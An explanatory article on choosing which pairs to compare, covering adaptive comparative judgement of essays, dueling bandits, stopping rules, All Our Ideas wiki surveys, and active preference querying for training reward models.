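None of these calculations helps choose the first pair, because every pair has the same expected gain if the program knows nothing about the options. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) explains why the next few pairs can also be poorly chosen. A weak essay that wins its first comparisons against other weak essays may next be paired with a strong one. The result is predictable, so it adds little information, and correcting the weak essay's score may take several more comparisons.

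One remedy is to begin almost at random and become more selective as the scores settle. A rule by the assessment researcher Elise Crompvoets and colleagues first picks the option whose score has the largest standard error. It then draws an opponent at random, with

chance of choosing j ∝ exp(−(score of j − score of i)² / (2 · SE²))

where i is the option already picked and SE is its standard error. When SE is 1.5 logits, an opponent 2 logits away is 41% as likely to be chosen as one with the same score. When SE has fallen to 0.4, the figure is about four in a million.

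Choosing the first pairs at random is somewhat inefficient, so De Vrindt and colleagues used the essays' text, which is available before any judging. They represented each essay as a list of numbers capturing features of its wording, and initially paired essays with similar numbers. As judgements came in, their rule gave less weight to textual similarity and more to the information calculated from the scores. In simulations based on two sets of essays, this reduced both the number of judgements needed and the inflation of SSR. The method relies on similar texts tending to have similar quality, which may not hold when the similarity comes mainly from the topic.

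Earlier marks or ratings can fill the same role. A project can use them to choose the first pairs but leave them out of the final scores, so that a student's past marks don't count towards the new mark.

### Dueling bandits look for a winner

Some systems have to keep showing people good options while they learn. A website that compares two ways of ranking search results is also serving a user who wants to find something. Researchers call this kind of problem a dueling bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In the usual version, each comparison has a cost, called regret. According to Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a common definition is

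regret = ½ · [(P(best beats i) − ½) + (P(best beats j) − ½)]

Suppose A is the best of four options and beats B 60% of the time, C 80% and D 90%. Comparing A with B has a regret of 0.05, comparing C with D has a regret of 0.35, and comparing A with itself has none. Many of these algorithms therefore search for the best option until they are nearly certain they have it, then show only that option.

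This is sensible for the website, but it leaves the weaker options with very few comparisons. By Lee's formula, it takes roughly 16 votes to establish that A is better than D, and 29 for A over C. If the algorithm drops each option at that point, the estimated gap between C and D has a standard error of about 0.95 logits, which is larger than the true gap of 0.81. The votes used to find the winner are therefore too few to rank C and D reliably.

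Busa-Fekete and colleagues also warn that the observed win rates may be biased, because the number of comparisons depends on earlier results. An option that loses early by chance may be dropped before more comparisons can correct its win rate, while one that wins early by chance stays in and has its win rate corrected by later comparisons. The scores of discarded options therefore tend to be too low, which matters if the people who wrote them receive those scores as feedback.

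The field also studies "pure exploration", where every comparison counts equally against the budget and the aim may be to find the best option, the top few or the whole order. Grading essays is a problem of this kind, so an algorithm with excellent results on regret may be a poor choice for an examiner with 300 essays to grade.

### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of comparisons per option. Under this rule, scores at the ends of the scale are less precise because options there have fewer close opponents. Stopping at a target SSR has a similar drawback, since individual scores can have large errors even when average precision is good.

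In *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) instead kept comparing pairs until every option's standard error fell below a target. They chose pairs with Crompvoets's rule and simulated pools of 250, 500 and 1,000 options whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1 logit.

| Target standard error | Fewest comparisons per option that could reach it | Average comparisons per option | SSR | True reliability |
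|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 33 | 39 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 44 | 52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second column assumes every pair is perfectly matched. True reliability is the squared correlation between the estimated and true scores. Pool size made almost no difference, and SSR was not inflated, probably because the pairing rule had a random element and each option averaged at least 30 comparisons.

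However, adaptive pairing helped little in such a uniform pool. Random pairs would have carried about 0.19 units of information on average, so reaching a typical standard error of 0.40 would have taken about 33 comparisons per option instead of 30. The main benefit was directing extra comparisons to the options that still needed them.

Gürel and colleagues then tried the rule on 50 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds learning English, with four of the researchers as raters. The target was a standard error of 0.40, with a limit of 40 comparisons per essay. The raters made 754 comparisons, which took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds each, or nearly 34 hours in total. SSR was 0.89, and the scores correlated at 0.71 and 0.73 with two sets of conventional marks.

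Four essays, all among the strongest, reached the cap without meeting the target. Gürel and colleagues suggest that raters find good essays harder to tell apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the standard error depends on the number of comparisons and the estimated gaps, and hard choices imply small gaps, which make answers more informative. A shortage of close opponents at the top seems a likelier cause, though it doesn't explain why weak essays met the target more easily. The cap was useful because without it a few essays could have used much of the remaining budget.

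### Stopping when the numbers first look good

Any statistic fluctuates as answers arrive, so someone who checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as it passes a threshold is more likely to stop when luck has pushed it up. Suppose two options are equally good and an analyst tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after every 50 votes, up to 500. The chance of finding a statistically significant difference in at least one of the ten checks is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test.

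Adaptive pairing makes this problem worse by inflating SSR. De Vrindt and colleagues cite Bramley's finding that SSR can be 0.95 when the true reliability is 0.70, so a project with a target of 0.90 would stop far too soon. A standard-error target is less vulnerable because an option's standard error depends mostly on how many comparisons it has had and how close its opponents were.

Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a different measure, posterior separation reliability (PSR), which uses the Bayesian model's estimates:

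PSR = 1 − (average variance of each score) / (variance of the estimated scores)

This formula resembles SSR, but the Bayesian model has already pulled uncertain scores towards the middle. If the model is right, the true variance is the sum of the two variances in the formula, so PSR in effect subtracts the error twice. If the estimated scores have a variance of 0.8 and the average uncertainty is 0.2, the reliability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80, while PSR is 0.75. If both are 0.5, the reliability is 0.50 and PSR is zero. Underestimating reliability in this way makes a stopping rule usefully cautious, but a project that chooses its pairs with KG-SSR needs other evidence too, because KG-SSR picks pairs to raise the same number.

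In principle, a Bayesian analyst can stop at any time, because the probabilities depend only on the answers and the prior. But stopping early is risky if the prior is wrong. If it assumes that the options differ widely when they are nearly equal, early flukes will look like real differences and the analyst will stop too soon. It is safer to set three limits before judging begins: a minimum number of comparisons per option, a small number of checks after that minimum is reached, and a cap on total comparisons.

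## Sharing comparisons with options that arrive late: wiki surveys

Most of the pairing rules so far start from a complete list of options. A city that asks residents how to become greener has no such list, because some of the best ideas may come from them. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, describe a survey that collects ideas and votes together. It asks one question, such as which of two ideas would do more to make New York greener. Respondents vote on as many pairs as they like and can add ideas of their own at any point. If the organiser approves an idea, later respondents vote on it too.

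The name comes from Wikipedia, which also grows through its users' contributions. The organiser's starting ideas are called seeds.

Salganik and Levy wanted to avoid a weakness of ordinary questionnaires, where people tend to choose from whatever answers they see. They cite an experiment that asked people what they value in a job. Nearly everyone picked one of the five prepared answers when the question included them, but nearly 60% gave an answer outside those five when it didn't.

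Their free website, All Our Ideas, grew out of a 2008 project with Princeton's student government and opened in February 2010, according to the site's *About this project*.

### Why late ideas fall behind

The simplest pairing rule draws every pair with equal probability. An idea added late then misses all the earlier draws, when the pool was smaller and each idea appeared in a larger share of comparisons. Each idea appears in 8% of draws when the pool has 25 ideas, but in only 0.7% when it has 269.

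New York's survey ended with 269 ideas and 26,604 usable votes. If its pool had grown steadily from 25 ideas and every pair had been equally likely, exposure would have looked like this:

| When the idea joined | Ideas in the pool by then | Expected comparisons by the end | Standard error of its score at best, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 518 | 0.09 |
| Halfway through the votes | 147 | 132 | 0.17 |
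| With a tenth of the votes left | 245 | 21 | 0.44 |

Contributed ideas are the reason for running a wiki survey, and uniform sampling measures them worst.

### The catch-up rule

Salganik and Levy therefore favour pairs that have had few votes. If a pair has n votes so far,

weight = 1/(n + 1)^α

share = weight / (sum of the weights of all pairs)

chance of being drawn = min(share, τ), rescaled so that all the chances add up to 1

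The exponent α sets how strongly the rule favours pairs that have been compared less often. The throttle τ limits how often any one pair appears, because respondents would soon tire of seeing it. Salganik and Levy chose α = 1 and τ = 0.05 as a first attempt and regard the best values as an open question.

Suppose 25 seed ideas have had nine votes on each of their 300 pairs when a new idea arrives. Each old pair has a weight of 1/10, for a total of 30. The new idea forms 25 pairs with no votes, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 25. It therefore appears in 25/55, or about 45%, of the next draws, compared with 25/325, or 8%, under uniform sampling. Each new pair's share is only 1.8%, which is too small for the throttle to have an effect.

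The advantage fades as the new pairs collect votes. Over the next 1,000 votes, the newcomer would get about 180 comparisons, compared with 77 under uniform sampling. By then, each seed would have about 290 in total. With α = 2, the newcomer would initially appear in 89% of draws, so it would catch up faster, but the survey would be dull.

The throttle matters in small pools. If a new idea joins five others that have nine votes per pair, each of its pairs has a 17% chance of being shown, which the throttle cuts to 5%. The other pairs' chances are also small, so rescaling the total to 100% raises it to 12%. The formula therefore doesn't always keep every pair below τ, although Salganik and Levy describe that as the throttle's purpose.

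The rule has a statistical advantage over most adaptive pairing because it depends on how many votes a pair has had, not on which idea won them. A lucky early win doesn't change an idea's later opponents, so the rule avoids the feedback that stretches the scale in adaptive comparative judgement.

### A different throttle in the code

Brazil's public-software portal, Software Público Brasileiro, hosts a copy of the engine behind All Our Ideas. The copy's pairing code, in *question.rb*, applies the throttle by capping each pair's weight at 0.05 before turning the weights into shares, whereas the published formula caps the share.

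The cap nearly disables the rule. A pair with no votes has a weight of 1 and a pair with nine votes has a weight of 0.1, but the cap cuts both to 0.05. Every pair with 19 or fewer votes is therefore equally likely to be drawn, and in the worked case the newcomer appears in 8% of draws, as it would under uniform sampling. The code also counts the two left-right orders of a pair separately, so a pair needs about 40 total votes before its chance starts to fall. For 300 seed pairs, that means about 12,000 votes.

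An earlier version of the file, also hosted by Software Público Brasileiro, has the same cap. If New York's survey ran on this code and its pool grew steadily, the average pair of seeds would have ended with about eight votes, and catch-up would rarely have taken effect. The exposures in the table above would then be close to the actual ones.

The later version's weights also lag slightly behind the votes, because it draws pairs in batches of 1,000 and makes a fresh batch after using about 100 of them. It permanently turns catch-up off once a survey has 1,000 active ideas.

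The developers planned to check whether the catch-up rule worked. Kapadia (2010), in *density.rb*, describes a nightly count of how often respondents saw each type of pair, from two seed ideas to two contributed ones. If the rule worked, the averages for all the types should converge. The check could have revealed the early cap, because the averages would have stayed apart for thousands of votes.

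### New York and the OECD

Salganik and Levy report two surveys from late 2010. In one, the New York City Mayor's Office wanted residents' ideas for its sustainability plan. In the other, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked about the most important action to take in education.

| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the survey | about four months | one month |
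| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses, including skipped pairs | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Votes used in the analysis | 26,604 | 23,845 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60, of which 6 were later withdrawn |
| Ideas submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Submitted ideas that the organiser approved | 244 | 231 |
| Ideas in the final pool | 269 | 285 |
| Contributed ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

New York's 269 ideas make 36,046 possible pairs. The survey averaged only 0.74 votes per pair, so at least 9,400 pairs had no votes. This generally isn't a problem for the scores, because a model can use indirect comparisons. Each idea averaged 198 comparisons, ten times the number that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

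The catch-up rule, even in its published form, has a problem when most pairs have no votes or only one. Because it works by evening out votes between pairs, it then barely distinguishes new ideas from established ones. An idea that joined New York's survey with 1,000 votes left would have had about ten or eleven comparisons under the published formula and about seven under uniform sampling.

A rule that counted votes per idea would do more. For example, the software could pick the first idea in each pair with probability proportional to 1/(its comparisons + 1), then draw an opponent at random. A new idea joining 268 others with 198 comparisons each would then appear in about 43% of pairs. This rule would also need a throttle, but it would keep working however large the pool became.

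### What the top tens show

Contributed ideas made up 91% of New York's pool, so nine of the top ten would be expected if they were exactly as good as the seeds. The actual count of eight therefore doesn't show that residents had better ideas than the Mayor's Office. For the OECD, the expected number is eight. Contributed ideas had lower average scores than the seeds in both surveys. Salganik and Levy attribute the success of contributed ideas to their number and the wider spread of their scores, which included some of the worst ideas as well as some of the best.

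Some of that spread is probably noise. The score is the estimated chance, out of 100, of beating a randomly chosen idea. For an average idea, the standard error is about 11 points after 21 comparisons and about 2 points after 518. Ideas with the fewest comparisons are therefore more likely to land at the top or bottom of the table by luck.

The content of the ideas is stronger evidence. New York's winner was a contributed proposal to ban fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in the city's watershed. Officials told Salganik and Levy they would have written a more general idea about protecting the watershed. Another contributed idea in the top ten was to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they didn't idle in port. It involved both freight and energy, which the office handled separately, and it wasn't among the seeds. An OECD official said the organisation wouldn't have worded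 an idea as "Teach to think, not to regurgitate".

The first and third of these examples are partly about wording. A respondent may choose the fracking ban over a vaguer idea because it is more concrete, and researchers can't distinguish that from support for the policy using the votes alone.

A later survey is better evidence that participants can supply what an organiser missed. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas to ask 1,000 Americans what mattered most in making AI safe for the public. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the pool, including all of the top five. If contributed and seed statements had been equally good, the chance of contributed statements taking all five places would have been about 0.3%, although it could be somewhat higher if some statements were shown more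 often than others.

### Who decides what respondents can vote on

A wiki survey gives respondents more say over the pool of ideas than an ordinary survey does, but the organiser still controls it. The organiser writes the question and the seed ideas, and must approve each contributed idea before other respondents see it. The Mayor's Office rejected 220 of New York's 464 submissions and the OECD rejected 303 of 534, because they considered those ideas inappropriate or duplicates.

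Nobody voted on the rejected ideas, so we can't tell from the results how popular they would have been. In New York, seed ideas are also hard to separate from contributed ones, because the Mayor's Office bulk-uploaded some ideas it had written down at community meetings.

Rejecting duplicates can also change which of the remaining ideas wins. Suppose 60% of respondents prefer bike lanes to parks and parks to community gardens, while the other 40% prefer parks to gardens and gardens to bike lanes. If the pool contains only bike lanes and parks, bike lanes win with a score of 60 to 40. Now add gardens:

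| Idea | Score without gardens | Score with gardens |
|---|---|---|
| Bike lanes | 60 | 60 |
| Parks | 40 | 70 |
| Gardens | not in the pool | 20 |

Parks move into first place because every respondent prefers them to gardens, although 60% still prefer bike lanes to parks. An organiser who rejects gardens as too similar to parks makes bike lanes the winner, perhaps without knowing it. Approving everything isn't neutral either, since a group could submit several weaker versions of its favourite idea for it to beat. The best safeguard is probably to write the approval criteria before voting begins and to publish the rejected ideas.

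Respondents can't choose which pairs they see. *Governor Genro tops President Obama on Citizen Feedback*, Salganik's post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, defends this restriction. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul used his group's software to rank 1,300 health-care ideas with 120,000 votes. The White House had instead let people pick questions for the president from a list sorted by popularity, and campaigners for legal marijuana pushed theirs to the top. With random pairs, campaigners have to vote many times before the idea they support comes up.

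One reader objected that a government shouldn't make it hard for people to support the idea they came to support. A member of the Brazilian team replied that ordinary elections also limit what voters can express. That is true, but voters in an election can choose any candidate on the ballot.

### Win rates and the strength of opponents

The website shows a live score based on each idea's wins w and losses l:

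score = 100 × (w + 1)/(w + l + 2)

A new idea starts with a score of 50. An idea with three wins and no losses scores 80, and so does one with 160 wins and 40 losses, although the second score is far more reliable.

The formula gives the same credit for beating a popular idea as for beating an unpopular one. This matters less with random pairs than it would in a Swiss tournament, because most ideas face a similar mix of opponents. But the mix changes as the pool grows. Seeds compete with other seeds early in the survey, while late ideas mostly compete with contributed ones, which were weaker on average.

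Suppose a typical seed beats a typical contributed idea 60% of the time. A seed that had half its comparisons before any contributions arrived would have a win rate of about 55%. An equally good idea that joined once the pool looked like New York's final one would have a win rate of about 59%. The win rate therefore slightly favours late ideas, and it is also less precise for them.

For their published results, Salganik and Levy used a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate value θ for each respondent and idea. The chance that respondent j prefers idea a to idea b is

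P(j prefers a to b) = Φ(θⱼₐ − θⱼᵦ)

where Φ is Thurstone's cumulative normal curve. The model assumes that respondents' values for each idea follow a normal distribution around that idea's average, with a standard deviation of 1. An idea's score is its estimated chance of beating a random opponent, averaged over all respondents. This takes account of the strength of opponents and stops a respondent with 100 votes from counting 100 times as much as someone with one.

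The two kinds of score correlated at about 0.95 in both surveys. The hierarchical model took about 36 hours to fit per survey, so the website's choice of a simpler formula was reasonable. Still, a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical discrepancy of about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to reorder ideas with similar scores. An organiser who can fund only three projects should fit a model before choosing them.

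### Filling in opinions that nobody gave

The hierarchical model estimates about 376,000 values for New York, one for each combination of 1,397 respondents and 269 ideas. The votes provide direct information on only about a tenth of these values, and the model estimates the rest from other respondents' answers.

Some of the gaps are unavoidable because early respondents had finished before late ideas existed. The model assumes they would have felt about those ideas much as later respondents did. That may be wrong if the audience changed during the survey. For example, the Mayor's Office publicised its survey at meetings in all five boroughs, and an idea that arrived after most of the meetings would have had different voters.

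People who vote a lot cause a related problem, and both surveys depended on them. If the site had kept only the first ten responses from each person and discarded anyone who gave fewer, it would have lost about 75% of the data.

Salganik and Levy imagine a survey in which vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more. Suppose 100 vegans vote 200 times each and 900 other people vote ten times each, in a pool of 269 ideas. Vegans cast 69% of the votes, so they dominate the win rate for an idea about bike racks. The hierarchical model reduces their influence but doesn't remove it. About 78 vegans and 65 other people would have seen the bike-rack idea, and the model uses their opinions to estimate those of everyone who didn't see it. Vegans are therefore 10% of the respondents but about 55% of the people on whom those estimates are based.

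Salganik and Levy suggest adding respondents' characteristics to the model, which would let it estimate a non-vegan's missing opinions from those of other non-vegans. This works only if the survey asks about the relevant characteristic. Adding characteristics also can't make the respondents representative of the city, and neither survey drew a random sample.

### Skipping until a favourite appears

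Respondents who can't choose between two ideas can click "I can't decide" and get another pair. In an earlier survey, Salganik and Levy caught someone clicking it repeatedly until a favourite idea came up, then voting for that idea. The software now marks any vote that directly follows a skip as invalid. New York's data contain 2,027 invalid votes, about 7% of all votes, and some of them were presumably honest. Salganik and Levy accept that loss and say the measure doesn't stop every kind of manipulation. A respondent could avoid this check by voting at random on the unwanted pairs, which would also add noise to other ideas' scores.

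Catch-up makes this easier for new ideas. In a pool of 269 with uniform sampling, any given idea comes up about once in 135 draws. In the earlier case with 25 seeds, the newcomer appears in almost every second draw under the published formula, so its author and a few friends could quickly give it a good record. The site has no log-in, and one person can vote as several respondents by switching browsers. An organiser can guard against this by leaving out the author's votes and checking whether a new idea's score falls after its first few dozen comparisons.

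### Pairs that respondents want to answer

Catch-up is a simple rule, and choosing pairs by expected information would extract more from each vote. But Salganik and Levy point out that volunteers can leave whenever they like, so what matters is

information per respondent = information per vote × votes per respondent

Closely matched pairs might provide more information per vote but less per respondent if they make people quit sooner. Suppose random pairs provide 0.12 units of information per vote and people answer 22 each, roughly New York's average, for a total of 2.6 units per respondent. If closely matched pairs provided 0.24 units per vote but were so hard or tedious that people left after ten, each respondent would provide only 2.4. Salganik and Levy didn't test how people react to closely matched pairs. They suggest that a future rule for choosing pairs could also favour those people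 enjoy answering, though that would give the most entertaining ideas more exposure than the rest.

### All Our Ideas today

Citizens Foundation, a non-profit that builds software for public participation, has taken over All Our Ideas. Citizens Foundation's *All Our Ideas* lists 30,957 surveys since 2010, with about 1.7 million ideas and 69 million votes. Each vote compares two ideas, so the average is about 79 comparisons per idea, though many ideas may have had only a few.

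The current version adds AI translation and moderation. Its description includes a promise that a new idea "immediately starts competing in the ranking", but no explanation of how the software chooses pairs. An organiser should therefore ask whether catch-up is on and which throttle it uses before relying on the software to give late ideas a fair number of votes.

Organisers also still decide how open the pool is. In 2024, New Jersey's AI task force had more than 2,200 workers rank 96 problems that generative AI might cause for the workforce. According to Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024), AI agents then wrote the first list of solutions and gave them Elo ratings before people reviewed them.

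An organiser can easily check whether late ideas got fewer comparisons, because the older code lets them download each idea's creation date, wins, losses and number of appearances. Salganik (2026), in *Wiki Surveys*, has released the data and code from the original study, so anyone can run the same check on the New York and OECD surveys.

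## Choosing which model responses to compare for a reward model

A wiki survey gets new options only when people submit them, but a language model can write new responses faster than anyone can read them. Projects that collect preferences for training AI are therefore limited by raters' time, not by the supply of responses. Active querying uses adaptive pairing to choose which responses raters compare.

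Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with a language model already trained to imitate good answers. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices.

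Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so 200,000 prompts make 24 million, and the responses change as the language model trains. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, which splits the comparison graph into 200,000 separate pieces. Comparisons for one prompt can still improve the reward model's scores for another, because the same network scores every response.

### What one answer teaches a reward model

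The simplest reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight:

score = w · φ(prompt, response)

Here φ is the list of features (4,096 of them in the language model LLaMA 7B) and w is the list of weights that the raters' answers have to determine. If Δφ is the difference between two responses' features, Liu and colleagues give the information in one answer as

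information = p(1−p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

The first factor is the familiar one for a Bradley-Terry gap. The rest depends on how much the two responses differ. Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and friendliness, each with a true weight of 1:

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in friendliness | Gap in logits | p(1−p) | Information about the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
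| Accurate against inaccurate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| Accurate but cold against friendly but wrong | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.250 | 2.25 |

(The last column treats the friendliness weight as known.)

Comparing the near-duplicates gives the most information about the gap between the two responses, 0.249 against 0.045 for the accurate and inaccurate pair. But comparing the accurate and inaccurate responses gives about 160 times as much information about the weight on accuracy, which, unlike the gap, carries over to other prompts. When two responses differ only in accuracy, the information about its weight peaks at a gap of 2.4 logits, where the better response wins 92% of the time. The best pair in the table is two very different responses that raters choose about equally often, because comparing them shows how raters trade accuracy against friendliness.

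*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from Google DeepMind. One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater might find either choice hard, but only the second gives the reward model information about how to answer the question.

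### Which prompts to ask about

One way to choose prompts is by how unsure the language model is about what to write. If it samples M responses to a prompt, its entropy is approximately

entropy ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log(probability of each sampled response)

The entropy is high when the language model spreads its probability over many different responses. Entropy takes little compute to calculate, but it is only loosely related to how much the reward model would learn from raters' comparisons. A request for a poem has many possible answers, so its entropy is high even if the reward model already predicts which poems people like.

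Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use a measure closer to the purpose. They train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses and every member of the ensemble votes for its favourite. With sⱼ as the share of votes for response j,

vote entropy = −Σ sⱼ log sⱼ

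Vote entropy is zero if all members of the ensemble agree. In each batch, the program finds the cut-off that best separates prompts with high and low vote entropy. It sends the high group to the rater and uses the ensemble to label the low group. The ensemble never trains on its own labels, since that would reinforce its mistakes.

On language models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, this method beat three others, including plain DPO on pairs sampled without selection. All four had equal budgets of up to 30,000 labels, which came from a reward model standing in for the human rater. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing prompts, though, because the winning method also trained the language model on its ensemble's labels, which didn't count toward the budget.

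### Which responses to sample

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) suggest sampling many responses but labelling only a few of the pairs, because writing a response costs much less than labelling a pair. In one test, a small model wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts based on film reviews, and their rule picked one of the 28 pairs for each prompt. The aim was to make the reviews more positive without moving the model far from its starting point. The chosen pairs gave a better balance between these goals than arbitrary pairs did.

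The responses have to differ, however. Han, Goyal and Ma point out that if a prompt's pool contains only near-duplicates, the reward model can't learn some of what it needs, no matter how many labels the project buys. In their simulations, a rule that favoured the responses the language model was most likely to write did worse than uniform sampling, and in one of the two settings it barely improved as the budget grew.

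*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the range of sampled responses limits what DPO can learn, and that DPO learns faster when good responses are sampled more often.

### Which pair to show

Paul Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the whole method. People compared short clips of simulated robots and video games. The program drew many candidate pairs, had each reward model in an ensemble predict the winner, and chose the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. When they used random pairs instead, the results were mixed, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement seemed to make performance worse.

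Later rules use an ensemble in different ways. Suppose three reward models have scored four responses to a prompt, in logits:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The common rules then choose quite different pairs:

| Rule | Pair |
|---|---|
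| Smallest average gap | A and B |
| Largest disagreement about the winner | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling | any two of A, B and C |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | D and one of the others |
| Largest gap in the best case | C and D |
| Largest average gap | A and D |

The **disagreement** rule picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across models. Here it picks B against C, because the three models give B an 18%, 69% and 96% chance of winning, and an answer would help show which of them are wrong. All three models put A's chance against B near 50%, so another answer on that pair would mostly record chance. Asghari and colleagues use this rule with an ensemble of 100 models, choosing the pair with the largest variance from 16 responses to each prompt.

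Singhal and colleagues add a filter that discards pairs like A and B. It averages the entropy of the ensemble's predictions for each pair and drops the pair if the average is above 0.6, which corresponds to a win probability between 29% and 71%. The filter therefore removes pairs with gaps of up to about 0.9 logits, which would be the most valuable ones in a fixed-list Bradley-Terry design.

**Thompson sampling** draws one reward model at random from the ensemble and picks the response that model scores highest. Double Thompson sampling does this twice to get a pair. Here the models' top-scoring responses are C, A and B, so D never appears. The method comes from dueling bandits. The reversed version pairs one model's highest-scoring response with another's lowest-scoring one to produce a wide gap.

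**Optimal design.** A D-optimal rule maximises the determinant of the information matrix, while a G-optimal rule reduces the largest remaining uncertainty about any gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both look only at how wide the uncertainty is. If an estimated gap is 2 logits, give or take 1.5, the interval is wide but the better response is already clear. If the gap is 0.2, give or take 0.6, the interval is narrower but the order is still in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

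width of the uncertainty − |estimated gap|

which is −0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. People often describe this as querying near-ties, but it takes account of uncertainty too. If the ensemble's standard deviation serves as the width, the rule picks B and C in the example, as disagreement does, and passes over the closer pair, A and B.

Zhao and Jun calculate the saving for a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A G-optimal rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² answers to find every winner. Zhao and Jun's rule stops querying the easy pairs and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the pairs in this case share no features, so an answer about one gives no information about the others, and a real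 reward model would lose less from the even spread.

### Which rater, and how many pairs at once

Raters differ in how reliably they choose the better response. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which each rater j has a parameter βⱼ:

P(rater j prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ · gap))

A rater with β near zero answers almost at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher score. An answer's information about the gap becomes β² · p(1−p). At a gap of 1 logit, a rater with β = 2 provides about twice as much information as one with β = 1. At a gap of 3 logits, the more reliable rater provides only about a fifth as much, because that rater's answer is almost certain. A project that chooses the pair and the rater jointly would therefore reserve its more reliable raters for close pairs. Liu and colleagues also describe versions in which reliability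 depends on the topic, so a doctor might get the medical questions.

However, the model treats disagreement among raters as error. A rater who consistently values brevity when most others value detail will look unreliable and get fewer questions. Liu and colleagues note that a project first has to decide whether to estimate average preferences, those of a particular group, or each person's own.

Labels usually arrive in batches, so the program has to choose many pairs before any answers come back. Taking the pairs with the highest individual scores can fill a batch with questions that all give the same information. D-optimal design avoids this by choosing the batch that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. Suppose we start with one unit of information about each of two weights, and each question adds one unit about one of them. Two questions about the same weight give a determinant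 of 3 × 1 = 3, while one question about each gives 2 × 2 = 4.

Han, Goyal and Ma argue that spreading questions evenly over the weights isn't ideal either, because some weights affect the trained model's behaviour more than others. They proved that with n labels, the shortfall of a DPO-trained model from the best possible one is proportional to

(1/n) · trace(I · Σ⁺)

The matrix I measures how much each direction matters to the final model's behaviour. Σ measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction, and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. With two directions, the trace is the sum of each direction's importance divided by its coverage. If one direction has an importance of 9 and the other 1, splitting the budget evenly gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Putting three-quarters of it on the more important direction gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so the project needs 20% fewer labels for the same quality.

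They also used the rule to select either 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. At both sizes, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's preferred responses more often when the model was trained on their selection than on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

### Near-ties or wide gaps

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on the same Anthropic dataset. They used a frozen small language model to turn each response into features and trained only the final layer. They collected labels in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment 50 times. Their five baselines were choosing pairs at random, by smallest estimated gap, by widest uncertainty, by D-optimal design, and by taking the first sufficiently uncertain pair found.

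Reward models trained with the new rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with any of the five baselines. D-optimal design started well but then improved slowly, while choosing the smallest gap started badly and almost caught up. In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The new rule did better than every baseline at all three budgets, though some margins were small enough to be due to chance.

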